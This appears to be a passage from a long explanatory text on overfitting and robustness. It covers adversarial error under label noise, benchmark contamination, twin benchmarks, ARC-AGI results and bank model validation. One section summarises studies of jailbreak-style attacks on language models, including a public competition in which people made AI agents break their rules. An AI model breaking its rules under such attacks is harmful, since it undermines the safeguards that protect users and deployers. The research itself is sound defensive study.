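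Suppose the data fall into K equally common clusters, each with a single true class, and a random fraction η of the training labels is wrong. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every cluster contains a wrong label if:

number of training examples ≥ (K/η) × ln(K/δ)

With 100 clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 92,000 examples are enough to give a 99% probability that every cluster contains a mislabelled example. A classifier that fits all the examples is then wrong somewhere in every cluster, so an attacker who can move an input by the width of a cluster can always cause an error. The adversarial error is therefore 100%, but the natural error can still be zero, because the classifier may be wrong only at the exact positions of the mislabelled examples.

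This holds for every classifier that fits the data, whatever its size. If two examples lie 0.1 apart and have the labels 1 and −1, any model that fits both has an L of at least 20. Bubeck and Sellke's smooth model avoids this because its training examples lie far apart. More parameters can help a model fit noise smoothly between distant examples, but not when a mislabelled example lies very close to a correctly labelled one with a different label.

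Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect by giving random labels to part of MNIST. As that part grew, adversarial error rose sharply and natural error rose much more slowly. When they randomised 15% of the labels, affecting about 9,000 images, ordinary training fitted every example. Adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked versions of the images, left 997 examples misclassified, 994 of which had random labels. This only partly supports their claim that adversarial training resists memorising noise, because the network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

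The same resistance also tends to keep adversarially trained models from learning rare examples with correct labels, which Feldman argued a classifier has to memorise. In one image network, training against progressively larger changes lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 95.3% to 92.8% and then 81.6%.

Results based on random labelling mistakes may exaggerate the danger. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthened the theory for uniformly random mistakes, but found in experiments that people's natural labelling mistakes do less damage. However, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proved that benign overfitting can leave a model highly vulnerable even when the true relation it is learning is smooth.

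### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training also brings back a form of overfitting that ordinary training often avoids. It chooses the parameters that minimise:

average over training examples of (largest loss on x + δ, for any allowed change δ)

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that error on attacked test images falls at first and then rises as training continues, even though the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives the error under attack at its lowest point and at the end of training:

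| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Rice and colleagues then varied the width of their CIFAR-10 networks. Error under attack followed a double-descent curve as width increased, and the widest networks were the most robust. But networks of every width overfitted, and were clearly less robust at the end of training than they had been earlier. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) also proves that a large excess of parameters can make simpler models, known as random-feature models, less robust on new data after adversarial training.

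Stopping training early worked better than any other single remedy, including penalties on the parameters and altered training images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to decide when to stop. A smaller network then reached an error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% they got by using the test set to choose when to stop. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier reduced the error to 40.2%.

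Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, report that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% over six years, and that extra computation improves it less than it improves ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far larger models and datasets could take it. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a curve to the loss. With N for parameters and D for training images, it has the form:

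loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Adding parameters shrinks only the first term, and E remains however large N and D become. Image quality affects both E and how much adding more images helps. The best network in the study reached 74% accuracy under attack. The curve predicts that this accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

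People did not do better than 90% either. In a small study by the same team, the attack had changed about 10% of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the test, and making a model more robust would not remove it.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more optimistic result, that failure rates in image models fall by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. That figure is an average over random changes, masks, image corruptions and artistic renditions, so it is weak evidence of how larger models fare against an attacker who searches for the worst change. The models also differ in how they were trained, so size may not explain the whole drop.

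### Attacks on language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran automated attacks on two families of language models fine-tuned as classifiers, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a small model's ordinary mistakes did not make it look less robust.

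The effect of size depended on the task. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the success rate of one strong attack fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to less than 20% on the largest. When they sorted spam from other email, the attack succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Attack success on the Qwen2.5 models varied less with size, and also inconsistently.

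The pattern was clearer with adversarial training, which cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to lower attack success to a given level, but they still used more computation overall because each round required more. They also kept more of their protection when the attack changed moderately, but no model reliably kept it when the attack changed a lot.

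When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, attacks on a model of fixed size succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if the trend continues.

Later studies also find that the benefit of size depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One attack needed 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest. Another needed only 2.8 times as much, and its success rate fell only from 99% to 94%. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each query to it takes about 14 times as much computation, and the 2.8-fold increase may reflect the extra computation needed to run a bigger model rather than any improvement in resistance.

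*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' answers, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack succeeded more often as size increased. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that small edits to exam questions sometimes lowered the accuracy of the largest model in a family more than that of the smaller ones.

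Human attackers have found weaknesses in much larger systems too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, held that March and April, in which almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules. The agents were language models with access to simulated tools such as databases. About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Robustness correlated only weakly with size or general ability. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as about ten times larger than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack. Attacks often transferred from one model to another, especially between models from the same developer, so shared training data or methods may explain more of the weakness than size does.

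## How much of a language model's test score is recall?

A language model can get a test question right by working it out or by recalling it from its training data, and both count equally toward its score. Researchers can estimate how much recall contributes by giving the model new questions of the same kind. When a team did this for school arithmetic in 2024, accuracy dropped by up to 8% in some models and hardly at all in the leading ones. No single figure holds for all models and tests. This method can also underestimate recall's contribution, because a model trained on reworded test questions may do better on new questions written in the same style.

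### How test questions reach the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can happen by accident because developers collect much of their text from the web, where people post and discuss public benchmark questions. Developers try to remove these questions by searching for strings of words or characters that also occur in a test, but this can miss reworded questions.

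Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They called a training text a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a function that does this by a different method.

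The search covered a 1% sample of Olmo 3's main training text and all of its fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test question, software picked out the training texts closest in meaning, and a language model classified each as a duplicate or not. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Spiesberger and colleagues then applied the filters that the developers of GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 have described, along with several others. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. Together, the filters removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

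Some of these matches may be false. The judge compared up to 500 texts with each problem, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs in a check against human labels. A second model rechecked its choices, but one remaining error was enough for a problem to count as contaminated. But the judge also missed some real duplicates, and the search left out 99% of the main training text.

Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, were also in the data for one stage of Olmo 3's training. The developers have since corrected this.

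### What copies do to a score

To measure how exposure to test questions affects scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. They then tested the model on both halves.

| Benchmark | Copies used in training | Accuracy before | After, copied half | After, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
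| MuSR | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | Reworded | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | Reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

On MBPP, training on exact copies of test problems mainly helped with those problems, as one would expect if the model had stored their answers. Reworded copies helped less with those problems but more with the rest, perhaps because they taught the model a method instead of particular answers. On MuSR, both kinds of copy raised accuracy by about 20 points on both the copied half of the problems and the other half. Training on texts that were only similar in topic had almost no effect on either benchmark.

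Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalisation for gains that extend to a benchmark's other questions but not to related benchmarks. The MuSR results fit this description, because accuracy on a similar set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. But guessing would score about 24% on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show any improvement. Training on the reworded MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another Python benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so that generalisation was not shallow. The training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and some of the improvement may come from imitating its reasoning.

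They then tested a more realistic rate of duplicates. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test problem. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples each, including four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR questions. On the other 125 questions, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. The effect on a typical benchmark may be smaller, because 5% of the training examples here came from one benchmark and the estimated rate came from short programming exercises, which are common on the web. The search had found no duplicates of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data.

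A developer can also inflate a score without training on any test questions, by saving many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best on the benchmark. Suppose 20 versions can each answer 70% of questions of a certain kind, and the benchmark has 1,000 such questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 2.7 points too high on average. The real inflation would be smaller, since versions of the same model get mostly the same questions right. This gain is luck and disappears on any new test, unlike the gain from reworded questions, which can carry over to new questions in the same style.

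### A twin for an old test

GSM8k is a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. To find out how far models had overfitted to it, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 new problems. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. They used no language models, which might have reproduced memorised problems. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

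A drop on the new test means little if the new test is harder, so the team checked this in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where chance is 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both.

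Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k, according to the final version of Zhang and colleagues' paper. (Scale AI's web page for the paper gives 13%.) The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size and release, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The most capable models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop.

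Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models' scores barely dropped. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

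A simple calculation shows why ability hides recall. Let a be a model's accuracy on new questions, and let m be the share of the questions it can't work out whose answers it has memorised:

score on the old test = a + m × (1 − a)

Suppose models have memorised 20% of the old test's questions (m = 20%). A model that can solve half the questions without recall scores 60% on the old test and drops by 10 points on the new one. A model that can solve 95% scores 96% and drops by only 1 point. So a small drop means the old score is about right, even if the model has memorised many of the questions. A larger model usually memorises more, but if it is also more capable, it has less to gain from memorising.

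Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation more directly by calculating the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The link is weak, and several models don't fit it. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the questions the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8k problems, and they assigned the test questions a high probability, but their scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that indirect causes, such as training on similar problems or choosing model versions by their benchmark scores, probably explain part of the overfitting.

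A twin test cannot detect every kind of score inflation. On MuSR, training on copies of some questions raised accuracy by about 20 points on both those questions and the rest, so a twin of MuSR would probably have shown no drop, although most of the improvement might not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

### The same problem with different numbers

Another way to test for recall is to vary a single problem while keeping its structure and difficulty the same. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, did this with the problem "Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is 7, because Alice is also his sister. In a variant, Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother, so the answer is 5.

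Each model had at least 30 attempts at each of four variants of the problem. Averaged across the variants, GPT-4o answered correctly 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models that answer without an extended reasoning stage scored below 40%, and many never gave a right answer. Accuracy differed widely between variants. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and nearly always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. With 60 attempts at each variant, the standard error is at most 6.5 points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

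The models had the skills the problem requires. Given the same kind of family, most could correctly answer how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original problem.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an earlier test that used templates to make variants of GSM8k problems, is now mainly of historical interest. Nezhurina and colleagues object that it does not conclusively show that strong models fail, and that its own results show GPT-4o and even Llama 3 8B performing well. Small differences in score between sets of variants also have to be compared with sampling error. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error on 100 questions is 4 percentage points, so scores of 75% on one set and 85% on another could easily be due to chance.

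Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better than ordinary ones but still varied widely. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on new versions of the problem, in case the original had entered their training data. One version, AIW Friends, replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares accuracy on it with accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of much harder mathematics. The distilled models are smaller ones trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning.

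| Model | Parameters | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| s1.1 | 32 billion | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 0.3% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 10.7% |

The larger distilled Llama model did far better than the smaller one on AIW Friends, while the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one. The two models in each pair differ by only a few points on MATH-500, so their scores there would not have predicted either result. Two closed OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% across three versions of the problem and varied much less. However, Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out contamination.

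Uneven performance shows that a model isn't applying one rule consistently, but doesn't prove that it is recalling answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the original problem became public, provides better evidence of recall. It was almost always right on the original variants and on a version with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on an unpublished version with both. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. This makes contamination plausible, but they could not inspect Claude's training data.

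The variants are also less uniform than they seem, since some mention the brothers first and others the sisters. Wording affects these models. In an earlier version of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), average accuracy rose when the problem stated that Alice is female, although the word "she" had already made this clear. The researchers acknowledge that their problems lack diversity. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

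*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) used a different kind of edit, changing one phrase in a school-level problem to alter its familiar conditions. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could lose 60% of their performance. This edit tests whether a model responds to a change in a familiar problem, so a failure may reflect a strong bias toward the usual conditions as well as a stored answer.

### Faulty tests and reworded questions in 2026

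In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software faults, and automated tests check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

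That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Bad tests lower the score of a model that solves problems correctly, while exposure raises the score of a model that has seen the expected solution. Exposure may also help a model pass the bad tests, if it remembers the particular form of solution they accept. Small differences between high scores are therefore poor evidence of which model is better at programming.

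In another case, outsiders found in July 2026 that the training data of Soofi S, a German and English model with 31.6 billion parameters, contained reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The developers had promised a full account of their data sources in the first versions of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). They explained the mistake in a third version, described in The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026).

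The developers had meant to include only reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, to teach the model the format of each test. Their software selected questions labelled "train". GPQA has no practice questions, but the website that hosts it gives all its test questions that label, so the software selected them. Soofi S's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, but nobody noticed the problem because the rise was gradual and resembled the progress on other tests. Without a second model trained on clean data, nobody can tell how much of the 11-point rise came from the leaked questions.

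When the developers dropped GPQA from their evaluation and recalculated the overall results for all 16 models, the ranking stayed the same. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the results with its own unpublished questions. The developers now compare their training data with every test question instead of relying on labels. This check should catch leaked questions, but the intended practice questions may also have raised scores. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, training on some of a benchmark's questions often improved accuracy on the others.

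### Why secret questions may not keep a benchmark useful

If leaks were the main reason why scores converge near the top of a benchmark, keeping the questions private should delay it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this idea on 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores approach its ceiling. Their index compares the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, on a benchmark with n questions:

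noise = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. Private and public benchmarks did not differ meaningfully, but only 4 of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

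The count of 29 also depends on the choice of formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on 1,024 questions. Their formula gives a noise of 8 points and an index of 0.78, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With n in place of √n, the noise would be 1.4 points and the index below 0.001. When they made this change for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% stayed in the same band, out of five.

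Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, even if its questions never leak. This can happen through repeated scoring. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that competitors ran the private test of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, about 10,000 times over four years. The benchmark's creators suspect that entrants overfitted to it as a result.

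Benchmark scores converge when the best models have all learned the task, even if the benchmark is private, so saturation alone doesn't show that models are recalling answers.

### Fast gains on unfamiliar tasks

If language models mostly recalled answers, their scores should stay low on tasks unlike their training data. The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI benchmarks to supply such tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score on the second version was 3.0% in May 2025, and it treats anything below 5% as probable noise. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that less than a year later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%. The best system in a public competition with tight computing limits reached only 24%.

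The third version replaces puzzles with interactive environments, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a plan to build hundreds that nobody has seen. A model has to find out by trial how an environment works and what the goal is, then reach that goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring method that compares the number of actions the model takes on its first exposure with a human baseline. Each level is scored from 0% to 115%, an environment's score is a weighted average of its levels, and the total score is the average over all environments. A model that finishes every level can therefore still get a low score if it wastes many actions.

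When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That run used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. The same model scored 99.9% that day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Because the model was the same, the extra 37 points came from the harness, not from the model's parameters or anything stored in them.

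Stored answers probably do not explain most of the rise in scores since March, because the foundation has not published the environments it uses for these scores. The results are therefore strong evidence against the view that large models can only repeat memorised solutions. They provide little evidence about the effect of parameter count, because successive models also differ in their training data, training methods and use of computation.

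They also do not show that the same models could handle an unfamiliar task of a different kind. Once a benchmark's format is public, developers can generate large numbers of similar tasks and train on them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* warns that gains on the ARC leaderboard may come mostly from such synthetic data, and outsiders cannot check because the developers keep their training data secret. Such training could raise scores on every environment, including unpublished ones, without improving performance elsewhere. To test for this, evaluators could also report results on a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend. If the model improved only on the main benchmark, that would suggest shallow generalisation.

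## How do validators test a model for these failures?

A validator is a person or team, independent of the developers, who checks whether a model is fit for its intended use. Validators measure a model's error on data it has not trained on, measure it again after changing the data or retraining the model, and compare the results with those of other models. They need several tests because each one misses failures that another can detect.

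Banks have tested models for these failures systematically since American regulators issued guidance on it in 2011. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes the tests that banks apply to models of credit risk, fraud and losses, and says that riskier models are tested more thoroughly. A useful example to follow through these tests is a neural network that Prakash R and colleagues trained on public data from Taiwan to predict which credit-card customers will default. Its inputs include each customer's age, credit limit, and six months of bills and payments. They compared the network with a linear model and with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

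### New customers and later months

The validator starts with customers who played no part in training. A common score for default models is the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen customer who paid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the scores for the Taiwan models:

| Model | AUC in training | AUC on new customers | Gap |
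|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.008 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.027 |
| XGBoost | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.035 |

The neural network's gap is more than three times the linear model's, so it has probably fitted some accidental features of the customers in its training data. It still ranks new customers better than the linear model does. A validator who picked the model with the smallest gap would choose the least accurate of the three.

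If the new customers come from the same months as the training customers, they share the same economy and misleading cues. An out-of-time test instead uses customers from a later period. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend scoring the model separately on successive periods to see whether its accuracy declines. This can reveal a cue that has stopped working, but only if it stopped before the test data ended. For example, if a model was developed and tested entirely in years of low unemployment, the test can't show how accurate it would be in a recession.

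### Errors by segment

A low average error may hide high errors for some groups of customers. To find these groups, the validator splits customers by variables such as loan type or credit score, or uses a clustering algorithm to group similar customers, and then calculates the error in each segment. The highest of these is the worst-group error, the same measure used in the Waterbirds experiments. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a model that is accurate for credit scores between 600 and 750 but fails below 500 and above 800.

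Validators can compare each segment's training error with its test error to help find the cause of a failure. If both are high, the model may be too simple for that segment, for example because it ignores how two inputs combine, and may need extra terms. If only the test error is high, the model has overfitted the segment and may need a stronger penalty on complexity.

Error rates measured on small segments are unreliable. For a segment of 50 customers with a true error rate of 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. A validator who tests 100 segments at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five to look abnormal by chance, even if the model is equally accurate on all of them. Testing by segment also can't show how the model performs on types of customer missing from the data.

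### Adding noise to the inputs

Sudjianto and Zhang recommend adding noise to a model's inputs to detect what they call benign overfitting. They use the term for a model that has fitted noise or minor variations in its training data, so it predicts historical data accurately but fails on new data. Theorists such as Bartlett use it for almost the opposite, a model that has fitted noise but still predicts new data from the same source well.

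The test used by Prakash R and colleagues works as follows for numeric inputs:

1. Run the trained model on the test customers, and record its predictions and its AUC.
2. Choose a small noise level b, such as 5%.
3. Make 100 copies of each customer. To each input of each copy, add b × σ × ε, where σ is that input's standard deviation and ε is a random number from a normal distribution with variance 1. Give the random numbers for different inputs the same correlations as the inputs themselves.
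4. Move any value outside the range of the original data back to the nearest limit, and round inputs that must be whole numbers.
5. Run the model on the copies without retraining it.
6. For each customer, calculate volatility = √(average of (new prediction − original prediction)²), then average this over all customers.
7. Calculate the AUC on each noisy version of the test set, using the true outcomes, and compare the average with the original AUC.
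8. Repeat the test on other models and at other noise levels.

The correlations in step 3 matter because a customer's monthly bills tend to rise and fall together. When the team added independent noise to each input, the changes partly cancelled and all three models looked more stable. Categorical inputs such as education need separate treatment because their categories have no natural distance between them. The team treated two categories as close if their average default rates were close, and allowed only combinations that occurred in the training data.

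A constructed example shows how the more accurate of two models can lose more accuracy under noise. Suppose 1,000 customers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100. Of those above 50, 90% default, as do 90% of those in five separate 2-point bands below 50. Everywhere else, 90% pay. Model A predicts default only above 50. Model B also predicts default in the five bands, so it has 11 cut-offs while A has one.

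Noise moves each customer up or down by a fixed amount, with equal probability. A prediction changes only if the customer crosses a cut-off. Noise of half a point moves about 5 customers across each cut-off. On average, 4.5 of these 5 predictions change from right to wrong and 0.5 from wrong to right, so the model makes 4 fewer correct predictions per cut-off.

| Noise | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy |
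|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 points | 81.6% | 85.6% |
| 1 point | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 1.5 points | 80.8% | 76.8% |

Model B is better if the inputs are accurate to within half a point, and worse if they are off by a point and a half. The validator therefore needs to know how much error the inputs will contain in use. The bands in this example are real, so B's losses don't show that it has fitted noise in its training data.

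On the Taiwan data, the neural network and XGBoost lost more AUC under noise than the linear model, but XGBoost still had the highest AUC on the noisy data. With noise in the numeric inputs alone, XGBoost's predictions were more volatile than the neural network's at low noise levels. When the team also changed the categorical inputs, the neural network became the most volatile because it relied more on those inputs. The team preferred XGBoost overall, despite its larger gap between training and test scores.

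To tell useful sensitivity from instability, Prakash R and colleagues looked at the customers whose predictions changed most. They varied one input at a time and checked whether the prediction kept moving in one direction. A steep but steady rise can be a correct response to an important input, but repeated rises and falls within a tiny range are more likely to reflect overfitting. XGBoost's predictions fluctuated in this way as the latest bill amount varied, and the team suggested requiring predictions to move in only one direction where that makes sense.

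Noise tests can also help validators choose between models that score equally well. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (Zhang, Tran and Weng, 2025) describes such a method for small clinical datasets. The method makes several noisy versions of the validation set, scores every candidate model on each, and selects the model with the best result on a cautious summary of its scores, such as the 25th percentile. It changes only the inputs, because flipping the labels would penalise the most accurate models most.

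The tests used two cancer datasets and scored models by how many true cases they would find, compared with random selection, if doctors could treat only 10% of patients. On cervical cancer, the model picked by the noise test did better on outside data in 60% of trials, and the model picked by ordinary validation did better in 27%. On breast cancer the figures were 52% and 20%. The remaining trials were ties. These results come from the noise levels that gave the method its largest advantage, so they overstate its benefit. The best level was 0.01 for the first dataset and 0.2 to 0.3 for the second, and a validator without outside data would have no sure way to find it.

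A model can pass any of these noise tests while relying on a misleading cue, if small amounts of noise don't disturb the cue.

### Simulating a shift

Since a validator can't wait for every possible change, banks also simulate some. The simplest way is to change the mix of customers in the test set. Suppose the neural network is wrong about 4% of high-income customers and 12% of low-income ones, and that 20% of customers have low incomes. Its overall error is 5.6%. If a recession raised the low-income share to half, the error would be:

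0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%

This calculation shows how much the model's accuracy depends on its current mix of customers. It assumes that the error within each income group stays the same, which is true only if customers in each group behave as before. In a real recession, people with the same income and payment history may default more often than before. Reweighting old outcomes cannot show the effect of this change, which is called a concept shift.

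A validator can also change the inputs, for example by lowering every customer's income by 20% and raising their debts. This shows how far the predictions move and whether the direction is sensible. But nobody knows which of these imaginary customers would have defaulted, so the validator cannot calculate an error rate without assuming how customers respond to hardship. Records from an earlier crisis avoid this problem, if the bank has them. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend testing against such historical outcomes as well as simulated conditions.

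### Retraining with new seeds and samples

A neural network starts from random parameters and usually processes its training examples in a random order. The random seed, a number that fixes these choices, can therefore affect the trained model. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend retraining with several seeds, with different splits of the data, and with new samples drawn from it. If the test scores vary widely, the original score was partly luck.

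Retrained models with similar scores can still make different predictions about individual customers. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of customers can disagree about as many as 20% if they are wrong about different people. Validators should therefore compare individual predictions as well as averages.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reported that models with equal scores on held-out data performed differently on stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions. Underspecification means that the training data and the held-out test don't determine which of many equally accurate models training will produce.

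This could happen with the Taiwan data. A customer's bills in different months are highly correlated, so one network could rely mainly on the latest bill and another on an earlier one, with almost the same accuracy. If the bank then changed its billing dates, the two might make very different predictions, and a validator could not tell from the original held-out data which to trust. Different types of model can also reach similar accuracy using different inputs, which Zhang and colleagues, who designed the clinical noise test, call the Rashomon effect.

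Validators can look for underspecification by running the noise and shift tests on every retrained model, not just the one the developers chose. If the results vary widely, a good result for one model may be luck, and the developers need data or constraints that favour the right solution. If all the models fail together, the cause is more likely something they share, such as the data or the training objective. Even when the models agree, they may all rely on the same misleading cue. Retraining the largest language models costs too much for this test to be practical.

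### Comparing with a simpler model

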